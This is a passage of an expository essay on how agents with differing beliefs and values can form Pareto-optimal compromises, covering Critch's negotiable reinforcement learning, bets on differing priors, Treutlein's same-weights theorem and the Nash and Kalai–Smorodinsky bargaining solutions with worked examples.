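In world one, the agents maximise u₁ + u₂, as they would if they had agreed about everything. It does not matter that both thought world one unlikely. In world two, agent 2 should give up as much as three units of its own utility to gain one unit for agent 1. Agent 2 accepted this in advance because it expects agent 1 to make the same sacrifice for it in world three, which agent 2 thinks is three times as likely as world two.

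### How disagreement about other worlds gets back in

When the agents agree about the actual world, their priors cancel, but they still have to choose λ₁ and λ₂. If they choose them by a rule that takes every world into account, their disagreement about the other worlds affects the weights.

For example, they might normalise their utility functions so that both have the same amount at stake in expectation. Suppose each agent could gain up to 10 units of utility in world one, 30 in world two and 10 in world three. By its own prior, agent 1 has 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 units at stake. Agent 2 has 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 14. The agents equalise these amounts by setting λ₁ = 1/22 and λ₂ = 1/14. In world one, agent 2's utility then counts about 1.57 times as much as agent 1's, although both agents have 10 units at stake there and gave it a probability of 0.2. Agent 1 has less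 weight because it expected to be in world two, where more is at stake.

The agents could avoid this by normalising within world one alone. But they would have to do the same in every other world, and this kind of rescaling left each of the cake agents 0.4 worse off. Bargaining directly over the λs would still let the other worlds affect the outcome, since each agent would judge an offer by its whole prior.

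### When the agents cannot tell which world is actual

Now suppose the agents learn only that they are not in world three, so they have to choose one action for both world one and world two. Agent 1's part of the sum is λ₁ × (0.2 × its utility in world one + 0.6 × its utility in world two). It gave "not world three" a prior probability of 0.8 and now thinks world two is three times as likely as world one, so its part equals λ₁ × 0.8 × its expected utility at those odds. Agent 2 gave "not world three" a prior probability of 0.4 and now thinks the two worlds are equally likely, so its part is λ₂ × 0.4 × its expected utility at even odds.

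With equal λs, agent 1 now has twice the weight of agent 2, even if the actual world is world one, about which they agreed all along. Agreement about the actual world restores the plain sum only if the agents can tell that this world is actual. If they later discover that they are in world one, the weights return to 1:1. By then agent 1 gives world one a probability of only 1/4 and agent 2 gives it 1/2, so the discovery halves agent 1's weight relative to agent 2's.

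### A machine with two owners

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch worked out the general rule for a long series of observations and decisions. Two parties, who may be people, companies or states, build a machine that observes something at each step and then acts for both of them. The parties have different utility functions and may disagree about how the world works, and so about what the machine will observe.

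Critch proved that a policy for the machine is Pareto optimal by the parties' own priors if and only if, for some λ₁ and λ₂ that are not negative, the machine always chooses the action that maximises

λ₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[u₁] + λ₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[u₂].

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far and a is everything it has done. Pᵢ(o | a) is the probability of those observations under party i's prior, given those actions. Eᵢ[uᵢ] is the utility party i would expect if the machine took the action under consideration, according to party i's beliefs updated on o. That expectation depends on what the machine will do later, which the same rule determines, so we have to work backwards from the last step.

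The machine estimates how well an action serves a party using that party's own beliefs, never an average of the parties' beliefs, even if those beliefs have led to bad predictions so far. Bad predictions reduce the party's weight. If the parties have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights stay constant and the machine maximises Harsanyi's fixed sum.

Critch's proof uses an imaginary coin to combine the two parties' problems into one. The coin lands on side 1 with probability λ₁ and side 2 with probability λ₂, where the λs are scaled to add up to 1. If it lands on side i, the world works as party i believes and the machine's goal is uᵢ. The machine cannot see the coin, so it has to infer the side from its observations. By Bayes' rule, the probability of side i given those observations is proportional to λᵢPᵢ(o | a), which is party i's weight in the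 formula. Any policy has the same expected score in the imaginary problem as in the weighted sum, so the same policy is best in both.

Such a machine acts as if facts about the world were evidence about which utility function is correct. Critch suggests that a person who balances several outlooks this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

The machine gives more weight to the party that assigned a higher probability to what the machine observes. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, says that the machine has to favour whoever had the more accurate beliefs, but a party gains no weight for being right about something the machine never observes, and an overconfident party can gain weight by luck. If a fair coin lands heads, a party that was certain of heads doubles its weight relative to a party that gave heads a probability of one half.

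### Alice, Bob and a cake of uncertain colour

Critch illustrates the theorem with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will either share a cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own probabilities, compared with 20 from sharing.

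No fixed weights lead to this policy. If r is Alice's share of the total weight, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, sharing it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Sharing scores highest when r is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, the same person gets the cake whatever its colour. Critch also rules out using the colour to break ties. At r = 1/3, for instance, sharing the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so Alice can never expect more than 20.

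If the weights can change, the robot can start from r = 1/2. Since Alice gave red nine times the probability that Bob did, a red cake raises r, her share of the weight, to 0.9 and she gets the cake. This requires a fairly large disagreement. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake would raise r only to 0.6 and the robot would share it. Both would prefer that, because each would expect only 18 from the bet. Ann and Bill, by contrast, value the second dollar as much as the first, so with equal λs they would stake everything on the slightest disagreement.

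Critch and Russell (2017) argue in *Servant of Many Masters* that people with different beliefs who look for a Pareto-optimal contract will tend to write one that settles bets between them, perhaps without noticing. If they made the bets explicit, they might find terms that both liked better. Critch and Russell add that the parties must still be willing to keep the contract after the bets have gone against one of them.

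### What the losing party sees

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests such a machine in a simulated grid of squares. Party 1 wants the machine to reach one square and believes its moves always work. Party 2 wants it to reach a different square and believes the ground is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of taking it somewhere unintended.

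In the first run, the moves always worked. The machine set off towards party 2's square. Each successful move had a probability of 1 according to party 1 and 0.8 according to party 2, so after eight of them party 2's relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value. The machine then turned towards party 1's square. In the second run, the ground was slippery and the first move went wrong. Party 1 had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero at once and no later observation could raise it.

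Desai and his co-authors worried that the losing party might want to end the arrangement. To estimate how much reward that party still expected at each point in the journey, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times from there, using that party's beliefs. In the first run, party 2's expectations held up until the machine turned, then fell sharply. In the second run, party 1's expectations fell without that delay. So a party may be content with the deal for some time while its weight shrinks, and then find that it has little left to gain by staying. Such a deal needs the same commitment as the cake machine.

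Critch's theorem also needs the parties to know each other's beliefs and to have stopped changing their own in response. Otherwise they may disagree only because one of them knows something the other does not. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she has not, she should treat his opinion as information. Critch suggests she might even give up some weight in return for the evidence.

Two of the reviewers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2018 thought that in practice people would struggle to state their beliefs precisely enough. One of them also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The theorem leaves fairness open because it does not determine the λs.

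The parties might also be dishonest. One reviewer argued that they would have a reason to supply a model that predicts well, since a worse one would reduce their weight, but Critch lists honesty as an unsolved problem. For instance, to get a higher λ at the start, a party might exaggerate how well it could do alone.

### Paying with weight

Ann and Bill bet dollars, while the owners of Critch's machine bet their influence over what it will do. The LessWrong post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* treats weight as a substitute for money in such bets.

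In the post's main example, Alice and Bob have 100 tokens to divide. Bob can exchange each token for $10 million, but Alice gets only a cent for each. Standard bargaining solutions give them 50 tokens each, since these solutions don't depend on the units of each person's utility. Both would do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice in cash. The post's author thinks $500 million would be a fair payment, though a commenter objected that this gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate. Parties who can't exchange money could instead compensate each other by transferring weight in the compromise utility function.

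We can describe the shifting weights in Critch's theorem as this sort of payment. Suppose Alice and Bob each start with half the total weight and stake all of it on the colour of the cake, split according to the probability they each give to red and green. Alice stakes 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green, and Bob does the reverse. If the cake is red, everything staked on either colour is divided in proportion to the stakes on red. Alice gets 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 of the total weight, as she does under the theorem. Gamblers divide their money among outcomes in the same way under the Kelly rule, which makes a bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run. Another post, *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, makes this comparison and bases its argument almost entirely on Critch's theorem.

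If a cautious party staked less to keep more weight after a loss, the weights would no longer match λᵢPᵢ(o | a), and the resulting policy would generally not be Pareto optimal. Losing weight also has wider effects than losing a dollar. If the cake turns out green, Alice has a ninth of Bob's weight in every later decision, including those unrelated to cake, unless new observations raise it again.

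### The objection that somebody must be wrong

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler do not think the oil bet makes Ann and Bill better off in the way ordinary trade would. They compare it with a trade between two people who each have an apple and a banana. The first likes an apple as much as two bananas, and the second likes a banana as much as two apples. They swap, so the first has both apples and the second has both bananas. The arithmetic is the same as for the oil bet. But Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil, whereas an onlooker has no grounds for calling either person's taste in fruit wrong.

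If p is the true probability of a high price, Ann's side of the bet is worth 2p dollars and Bill's is worth 2(1 − p) dollars. Ann's side is worth more than $1 only if p is above one half, and Bill's only if p is below one half, so they could not both expect to gain if they agreed on p. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement, where both people accept a bet only because their beliefs differ, spurious unanimity.

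Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test for calling a change an improvement. Everyone affected must prefer it by their own beliefs, as usual, and there must also be a single set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it. Nobody has to hold those beliefs, so the test is more permissive than the 2004 rule of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which applied only where people's actual beliefs agreed.

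Some trades between people with different beliefs pass the new test. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose its initial $1 million if it fails. She gives it a 90% chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry gives it only a 30% chance, but he is willing to put up the $1 million for half the profit because he expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Both would still want the deal if Barry were as optimistic as Agnes, so the trade is a way to share risk and does not depend on their different beliefs.

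Gilboa and colleagues proved that the shared probabilities required by the stricter test exist if and only if, for every choice of fixed weights, the change raises the weighted sum of utilities in at least one world. The oil bet fails the test because, with equal weights, the sum is 2 in both worlds, with or without the bet.

Critch's cake policy does worse. Alice's and Bob's utilities add up to 40 if the robot shares the cake, but only 30 if it settles their bet, whatever the colour. Settling the bet therefore lowers their average expected utility from 20 to 15 under any shared prior, although each of them expects a rise from 20 to 27 under their own prior. The policy is Pareto optimal in Critch's sense, but anyone with a single prior over the colour would expect it to lose a quarter of the total utility that sharing would give.

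The test allows some investments that look like bets. Suppose Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income, which they can exchange for a joint investment. It pays 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in one state, the reverse in a second state, and 4 to each of them in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart is certain of the second. The investment passes the test because both would also want it if they thought the three states equally likely. It would not count as an improvement under a stricter rule by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, which uses only beliefs that lie between those of the people involved. Gilboa and colleagues defend their wider range of beliefs by arguing that when people disagree, at least one of them is mistaken, and perhaps they all are.

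### The defence of betting

The finance economist Darrell Duffie replied to this line of argument in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading* (2014). If two adults understand that they are trading only because they disagree, and the trade harms nobody else, he sees no good reason for society to stop them. He also questions whether beliefs deserve different treatment from tastes, because a person's choices may not be enough to tell the two apart.

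Ann gives a high oil price a probability of 2/3 and values a dollar at 1 whether the price is high or low. Someone who thought both prices equally likely, but valued a dollar at 4/3 when oil was expensive and 2/3 when it was cheap, would make all the same choices. That person might have large fuel bills and want insurance. A regulator who wanted to ban bets and allow insurance would have to find out which description fit Ann.

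The same difficulty affects the weights λᵢpᵢ(w). Only the product of probability and utility enters the sum, so we can move a factor from one to the other without changing the policy. For example, we can describe both Ann and Bill as thinking the two prices equally likely if we let their utilities depend on the oil price. Their priors then cancel, and they maximise a plain sum of utilities. The condition that agents agree about the actual world therefore has a definite meaning only if we can separate what they believe from what they want.

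Gilboa and colleagues accept that choices alone may not separate beliefs from tastes, but point out that people distinguish them in other ways. Someone thinking of retiring to Greenland in twenty years would ask an expert how warm it will be, but not whether they will enjoy warm weather. People also criticise each other's probabilities as unreasonable far more readily than each other's tastes.

Crès and Tvede's *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* (2018) makes a different argument, which grants that beliefs and tastes are separate. It adds two risk-averse people to the oil example. Cai shares Ann's beliefs and has $2 if the price is high but only 10 cents if it is low. Djal shares Bill's beliefs and has 10 cents if the price is high and $2 if it is low. Cai insures herself by paying Ann $1 if the price is high and receiving $1 from her if it is low, and Djal makes the opposite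 trade with Bill. Within each pair the beliefs are the same, so neither trade is a bet. Yet Ann ends up with $2 if the price is high and nothing if it is low, and Bill ends up with the reverse. All four have what they would have had if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other.

Crès and Tvede then set three conditions for a regulator. It should allow trades between people with the same beliefs. If it allows several such trades separately, it should allow them side by side. And if it allows two unrelated trades side by side, it should allow either of them alone. The regulator must therefore allow the two insurance trades together. The package of Ann's bet with Bill and Cai's trade with Djal has the same outcome, so the regulator must allow that too, and hence the bet alone. In general, only a regulator that permits every voluntary trade meets all three conditions.

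The stricter test of Gilboa and colleagues violates the second condition, because no shared belief makes the combined package better for both Ann and Bill. They could defend this by saying that the package leaves Ann and Bill holding opposite bets. Someone else might give up the third condition, because it lets a regulator approve two insurance trades and then divide the result into a bet and something else. But in an earlier version of their paper, Crès and Tvede (2016) warned that if a regulator judged trades one at a time, traders would waste time looking for partners who could help them get round the rule.

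### What the dispute means for a compromise

Gilboa and colleagues ask when an outsider should call a trade an improvement, and they take no position on whether to regulate markets. An agent deciding whether to join a compromise has only its own prior to use, and by that prior the bet is a gain. If it refused the bet on the grounds that somebody must be wrong, it would give up that gain.

The objection does give the agent a reason to check its prior first. Duffie cites a theorem by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey that traders who differ only in their information, and know this about each other, will not trade, because each would take the other's willingness to bet as a sign of bad news. The shifting weights therefore suit only disagreements that remain after the agents have learned from each other's opinions, as Critch assumes. Agents who cannot communicate would have to work out each other's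 opinions some other way.

Economists have also looked for ways to keep a weighted sum without endorsing every bet. Pivato, in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, requires a planner to respect unanimous preferences only if they would remain stable in the long run as people learned more. Pivato and Tchouante Ngamo (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, require this only for gambles on events whose probabilities everyone very nearly agrees about. In both cases the planner must still maximise a weighted sum of utilities, so Harsanyi's conclusion does not depend on a common prior about everything.

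Agreement can be misleading too. Pivato and Tchouante Ngamo discuss what Mongin and Pivato call complementary ignorance, where people agree on a probability only because each has different private information. Two agents might both give the actual world a probability of 0.2 for unrelated reasons, and both might change their minds if they pooled what they knew. Without pooling, their priors would still cancel and they would maximise the plain weighted sum, but the action they chose might be wrong given their combined information.

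## Alice and Bob divide their resources: one trade ratio for everyone

Agents who agree about every probability still have to decide how much each agent's utility should count. Treutlein examines this with an example without uncertainty, adapted from one of Armstrong's. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. We can picture them as too far apart to send each other anything. But both care about what happens in both places, and each can spend resources on Alice's goals or on Bob's.

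Alice gets one unit of utility from every unit of resources that either agent spends on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns. An agent who spends y units on them gives Bob a utility of √(2y), so half a unit gives him 1, but it takes 2 units to give him 2 and 4.5 units to give him 3. The returns diminish separately for each agent's spending, so Bob gets a total of 2 if he and Alice each spend half a unit on his goals, but only about 1.41 if one of them spends a whole unit.

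With no deal, Alice spends her 10 units on her own goals and Bob spends his 5 on his. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

### How unequal trade ratios waste resources

Both can easily do better. Bob's fifth unit adds only about 0.33 to his utility but would add 1 to Alice's. If Alice spent half a unit on Bob, she would lose 0.5 and he would gain 1. With both changes, Alice gets 10.5 and Bob gets about 3.83. Alice can start helping Bob at almost no loss to herself, since spending 0.02 units on him gives him 0.2. Treutlein credits this idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who called it marginal charity.

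To see where such trades run out, suppose an agent counts one unit of Bob's utility as worth r units of Alice's. This trade ratio r is Bob's weight divided by Alice's. Giving Bob a utility of x in one place costs x²/2 units of resources, and at that point each further unit of his utility costs about x units of Alice's. The agent therefore keeps spending on Bob until x = r, by which time it has spent r²/2. (This holds up to r = √10, where Bob runs out of resources.)

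Now suppose each favours their own goals, so Alice uses a ratio of 1 and Bob a ratio of 3. Alice spends 0.5 units on Bob, and Bob spends 4.5 on himself and 0.5 on Alice. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 4. If they both used a ratio of 2, each would spend 2 units on Bob. He would still get 4, but Alice would get 11.

The extra unit comes from moving Bob's share of the spending to where it does him more good. In general, if Alice uses a ratio of r₁ and Bob uses r₂, Bob gets r₁ + r₂ and Alice gets 15 − (r₁² + r₂²)/2. If both switch to the average ratio, Bob gets the same as before and Alice gains the square of half the difference between r₁ and r₂. Without a deal, Alice and Bob in effect use ratios of 0 and √10, so a common ratio could give Alice 12.5 instead of 10 without reducing what Bob gets.

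### The same-weights theorem

Treutlein proved a general version of this result for any number of agents. It assumes that their utility functions are additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent's action. For agent i,

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ,₁(a₁) + uᵢ,₂(a₂) + … + uᵢ,ₙ(aₙ),

where aⱼ is what agent j does and uᵢ,ⱼ(aⱼ) is what agent i gets from it.

According to the first part of the theorem, the outcome is Pareto optimal if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum and every weight is positive. This is because each utility function splits into one contribution per agent, so the weighted sum does too. When each agent makes its own part of the sum as large as possible, the whole sum is as large as possible. We already saw that an outcome with the highest sum is Pareto optimal if all the weights are positive.

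The second part is the converse. If two agents maximise sums with different weights, and the boundary of what each agent can achieve is smooth, the outcome is not Pareto optimal. Only the ratio of the weights affects what an agent does, so weights of 1 and 2 are equivalent to weights of 10 and 20.

To prove this, Treutlein supposes that the outcome is Pareto optimal and shows that all agents must then be using the same weights. The outcome maximises some weighted sum, by the earlier argument about lines and convex regions. Each agent's contribution must also maximise that sum among the contributions the agent could make, since otherwise switching to a better one would raise the total. When plotted, the contributions one agent could make form a region, with its actual contribution on the edge. If the edge is smooth, only one straight line touches the region at that point without cutting into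 it, and the line's slope gives the ratio of the weights. The agent must therefore be using the same weights as the overall sum, and so must every other agent. With more than two agents, the lines become planes, and Treutlein uses Lagrange multipliers to make the same comparison.

The smoothness condition matters because several lines can touch a region at a kink. A barter example in John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) has such kinks. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They maximise a weighted sum by multiplying Jack's values by a ratio r, then giving each object to whoever values it more. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so Jack should get it if r is above 2. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, so Jack should get it only if r is above 3. Every ratio between 2 and 3 gives the same allocation, so Bill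 could use 2.2 and Jack 2.8, and they would make the same swap as if they had agreed on 2.5. Treutlein expects kinks to allow only slight differences in weights.

Oesterheld had already argued in 2017 that agents should not bias the sum towards their own values. If they do, they are still maximising different sums, so they could keep trading until their sums were nearly the same. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions must each choose between 10 units of utility for themselves and 15 for the other. If both give their own utility double weight, both take the 10, although they could have had 15 each. With a smaller bias they would accept this trade, but any bias would make them miss some trades with smaller gains. Oesterheld was moderately confident that every biased compromise is wasteful in this way, but had no formal proof. Treutlein's theorem provides one for additively separable utilities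 and smooth boundaries.

The theorem doesn't show that the common weights have to be impartial, which Oesterheld also wanted. For example, if Alice and Bob both used a ratio of 0.5, Alice would get 14.75 and Bob 1, and no alternative would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. So the theorem rules out each agent favouring itself, but allows them all to favour Alice.

### Which ratios both would accept

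If Alice and Bob use the same ratio r, each spends r²/2 on Bob. Alice gets the remaining 15 − r² units and Bob gets 2r.

Alice accepts if 15 − r² is at least 10, so r can be at most √5, or about 2.24. Bob accepts if 2r is at least √10, so r must be at least about 1.58. Every ratio between these limits gives both of them at least what they would have had alone.

| Common ratio r | Each spends on Bob | Alice gets | Bob gets |
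|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | Alice 0, Bob 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 1 (plain sum) | 0.5 | 14 | 2 |
| 1.58 (Bob's limit) | 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| 1.92 | 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.84 |
| 2.01 | 2.02 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| 2.24 (Alice's limit) | 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 |

The plain sum of their utilities corresponds to r = 1, which is outside this range. Bob would have to spend 4.5 of his 5 units on Alice, while she would spend only 0.5 of her 10 on him. He would end up with a utility of 2, so he would prefer no deal. The result is still Pareto optimal, and the sum of 16 is the highest possible.

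Equal weights fail here only because of the units in which Treutlein happens to state Bob's utility. If we double all of Bob's numbers, his preferences stay the same, but maximising the plain sum means using a ratio of 2 in the original units. Alice then gets 11 and Bob gets 4 in his original units, and both accept. If we triple his numbers instead, the ratio is 3 and Alice gets only 6, so she refuses.

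An acceptable ratio also doesn't require the agents to make equal sacrifices. At r = 2, Bob spends 3 of his 5 units on Alice, and Alice spends only 2 of her 10 on him. Bob still gains, because Alice's 2 units do as much for him as the 2 he keeps.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Alice would like a ratio near 1.58 and Bob would like one near 2.24. Nash asked what two people would settle on if they were equally good at bargaining and knew each other's tastes. His answer rests on four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008) restates in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*:

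- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If the two people's positions are symmetrical, they get equal payoffs.
- Changing the unit or zero point of someone's utility function does not change what the two people agree to do.
- If some options disappear but the agreed one is still available, they keep to it.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the outcome with the highest product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point.

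With a common ratio of r, Alice gains 5 − r² and Bob gains 2r − √10. The product (5 − r²)(2r − √10) is highest when 3r² − √10·r − 5 = 0, which gives r ≈ 1.92. Alice gets about 11.31, a gain of 1.31, and Bob gets about 3.84, a gain of 0.68. Alice's gain divided by Bob's is also r, because the weights at the Nash solution are always the inverses of the gains.

A step in Nash's proof shows that the Nash solution maximises a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. If we measure each person's utility from the disagreement point, in units of their gain at the Nash solution, the solution is at (1, 1), where the product is 1. If another possible outcome had a sum above 2, the two people could toss a heavily biased coin that usually gave them (1, 1) and occasionally gave them the other outcome. Their expected gains would then have a product slightly above 1, but the highest possible product is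 1. So no outcome has a sum above 2, and the Nash solution maximises the sum in these units. Using these units means dividing each person's utility by their gain at the Nash solution, which is the same as giving it a weight of one over that gain.

No possible outcome has a sum above 2, so the region of possible outcomes fits inside a larger, symmetrical region with the same limit. In the larger region, the first two conditions leave (1, 1) as the only solution. The fourth condition ensures that removing the extra outcomes doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) is also the solution for the original region. The third condition allowed Nash to change the units earlier in the proof.

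The barter example works the same way. In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and gets the pen, the toy and the knife in return. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so Jack's weight is 12/5 = 2.4 times Bill's. That is between 2 and 3, the range in which maximising the weighted sum leads to this swap.

These weights make everyone's weighted gain equal. Alice's is 1.31, and Bob's is 1.92 × 0.68 = 1.31. The Nash solution therefore meets Oesterheld's condition that everyone should gain equally, provided we compare utilities at the ratio the solution itself sets.

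People who doubt that the bargainers are equally skilled can drop the symmetry condition. According to Kıbrıs, the remaining conditions allow a family of rules that raise each person's gain to a power reflecting their bargaining strength, then multiply the results. By varying these powers, we can make any ratio strictly between 1.58 and 2.24 the solution for Alice and Bob. Other economists object to the fourth condition. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes it and derives rules that still multiply utilities, but with weights that depend on the outcome.

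### Choosing the outcome before the weights

Bob's loss under the plain sum illustrates why Treutlein would have agents choose the outcome first and then work out the weights. A general rule for normalising utility functions, such as giving them all the same range or variance, may not account for what the agents would get without a deal. The Nash solution avoids this problem because it is selected only from outcomes that give every agent at least its disagreement payoff. The slope of the boundary at the chosen outcome then determines the weights.

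The drawback is that the agents have to know everything they could achieve together and what each would get without a deal, and a mistake about either changes the weights. Suppose Bob would lose 3 of his 5 units without a deal, which would make his disagreement payoff 2 instead of 3.16. The Nash ratio would fall from 1.92 to about 1.67, and Bob would get 3.33 instead of 3.84, although he could still bring all 5 units to a deal.

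The agents only need to bargain over the ratio once, and can then apply it to decisions they did not foresee. If the facts are still uncertain, they should bargain over expected utilities for the whole policy. Bargaining separately in each situation would bring back the loss that the cake agents suffered when they rescaled for each flavour.

Agents who cannot communicate also have to choose the same bargaining solution independently. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. The Nash solution is simple, it was the first one published, and economists have derived it from several sets of conditions. Google Scholar searches consistently found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, though Treutlein concedes that Nash's fame and the solution's earlier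 publication may explain some of this.

Models of how people bargain also give the Nash solution some support. In one, two people take turns proposing a division, and both lose from delay. Kıbrıs reports that as they become more patient, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. In another, by the economist Eric van Damme, each person names a bargaining rule. If the two rules conflict, they exclude any division that gives either person more than they asked for, then apply the rules again to the divisions that remain. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both people to name Nash's. In both models, people can make each other offers or demands. Treutlein hopes similar results would hold for agents without any contact, but this is a conjecture.

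With three or more agents, a deal that is better for everybody than no deal may still be unstable, because two of them might do better still by making a deal that leaves out the third. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution is sometimes unstable in this way. If utilities are additively separable, there is always a stable outcome, one that no group would want to leave, provided each group expects the other agents to respond with whichever policy is worst for the group among those that are Pareto-optimal for the others. If the group instead expects the others to pursue their own goals separately, there may be no stable outcome.

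### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes the main rival to the Nash solution. It replaces Nash's fourth condition with the requirement that you should not end up with less when new options become available and the best that the other person could hope for stays the same. The Nash solution can violate this requirement, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meets it by giving each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

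The result for Alice and Bob depends on which outcomes count as possible. Treutlein's version counts all of them, including those that one agent would refuse. Alice could get at most 15, a gain of 5, if both agents spent everything on her. Bob could get at most about 7.63, a gain of 4.47. Each gets about 19% of their own largest gain at r ≈ 2.01, where Alice has 10.96 and Bob has 4.02.

Kıbrıs attributes this version to a later paper by Kalai and Rosenthal. The standard version considers only outcomes that both people would accept. Alice can then get at most 12.5 and Bob at most 4.47. At r ≈ 1.92, each gets about 52% of their largest possible gain, and this outcome is almost exactly the Nash solution.

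Treutlein prefers the Nash solution to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution partly because it gives more weight to a goal that more agents share. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have the same utility function, agent 3 has a different one, and the three must divide one unit of surplus between the two goals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal. The Nash solution gives two-thirds to the goal that agents 1 and 2 share, because their gain counts twice in the product of gains. Treutlein thinks two agents should not get a smaller share just because they want the same thing. This argument has less force for someone who thinks goals should count equally however many agents hold them.

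If Alice used the Nash ratio of 1.92 and Bob used 2.01, they would waste very little. Alice would lose the square of half the difference, or about 0.002. Even if each used their preferred end of the acceptable range, 1.58 for Alice and 2.24 for Bob, Alice would get 11.25 and Bob would get 3.82, only slightly less than in the Nash solution. The same-weights theorem shows that using different weights is wasteful, but not how wasteful. In this example the waste is small unless the ratios are far apart, which helps agents who have to guess each other's ratio.

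### When a common goal does not say who should act

Once Alice and Bob have agreed on r, each can also work out the best use of their own resources without knowing exactly how the other will spend theirs, because their utility functions are additively separable. Oesterheld shows that if every agent's utility function has this property, so does any weighted sum of them, and each agent can maximise the part of the sum that depends on its own actions.

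The assumption is reasonable for agents in separate parts of the universe whose actions do not interact physically. But some agents have values that link distant places. For example, someone who wants the average happiness of all beings to be high cannot evaluate a happy life in one place without knowing how happy everyone else is. Someone who wants a theorem proved at least once somewhere does not benefit from a second proof. Treutlein's framework also excludes agents for whom a good has diminishing returns across the whole universe.

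If Bob were such an agent, Alice would need more resources to help him as much. Suppose his utility were √(2y), where y was the total that both agents spent on his goals. His own 5 units would already count towards y, so Alice's first unit would add much less than before. No trade could benefit both agents, and having no deal would already be Pareto optimal, because Alice would have to spend as many units as Bob to advance his goals by the same amount.

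Even with separable utilities, the agents may face ties. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players with different tastes can send each other cake, and each gets utility in proportion to the amount of cake:

| Player | Owns | Utility per strawberry cake | Utility per vanilla cake | Utility with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 | 3 |
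| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For almost any weights, the sum is highest when one player gets all the strawberry cake and one gets all the vanilla. At least one player then gets nothing and would have been better off without a deal. Bob's returns diminish, however, so a small change in the ratio only slightly changes what each agent spends.

The cake players can all gain only if the weights make two of them tie for a flavour. For example, if player 3's utility has a weight of 2 and the others' have a weight of 1, player 2 gets both strawberry cakes, and a vanilla cake adds the same amount to the weighted sum whether player 1 or player 3 eats it. Giving player 1 two and a half vanilla cakes and player 3 one and a half leaves everyone better off. But the sum would be just as high if player 1 got all four, so maximising it does not determine how to divide the vanilla cakes.

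Treutlein shows that such ties can leave an agent worse off than with no deal if the agents choose different ways of reaching the same outcome. Suppose two agents plan for each to gain 1. Many pairs of actions would achieve this. Agent 1 might act so that it gains 2 and agent 2 loses 1, expecting agent 2 to do the reverse. But if agent 2 instead acts so that each gains 0.5, agent 1 ends up with 2.5 and agent 2 with −0.5. The outcome is still Pareto optimal, as it always is in such cases if utilities are separable. Treutlein thinks the problem will rarely arise in practice, because it requires both agents' boundaries to have straight stretches with exactly the same slope.

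Without separability, the agents can miss the best outcome. Oesterheld illustrates this with "Platonia five", adapted from a puzzle by Hofstadter. An eccentric trillionaire writes to 20 people who reason alike and cannot communicate. If exactly five of them reply within 48 hours, those five get $1 billion each. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

The players' positions are identical, so they can easily choose weights and agree to maximise the total money won. That total is $5 billion if exactly five people reply and zero otherwise. But a player who knows this still does not know whether to reply. If they all reason the same way to a definite answer, either all 20 reply or none do.

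The best they can do is to randomise. If each player replies with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that exactly five reply is

15,504 × p⁵ × (1 − p)¹⁵,

where 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five people out of 20. This is highest at p = 1/4, where it is about 20%. Each player then has about a 5% chance of winning. Four times out of five, too many or too few people reply and the money is lost, even though everyone has the same goal and follows the best rule available.

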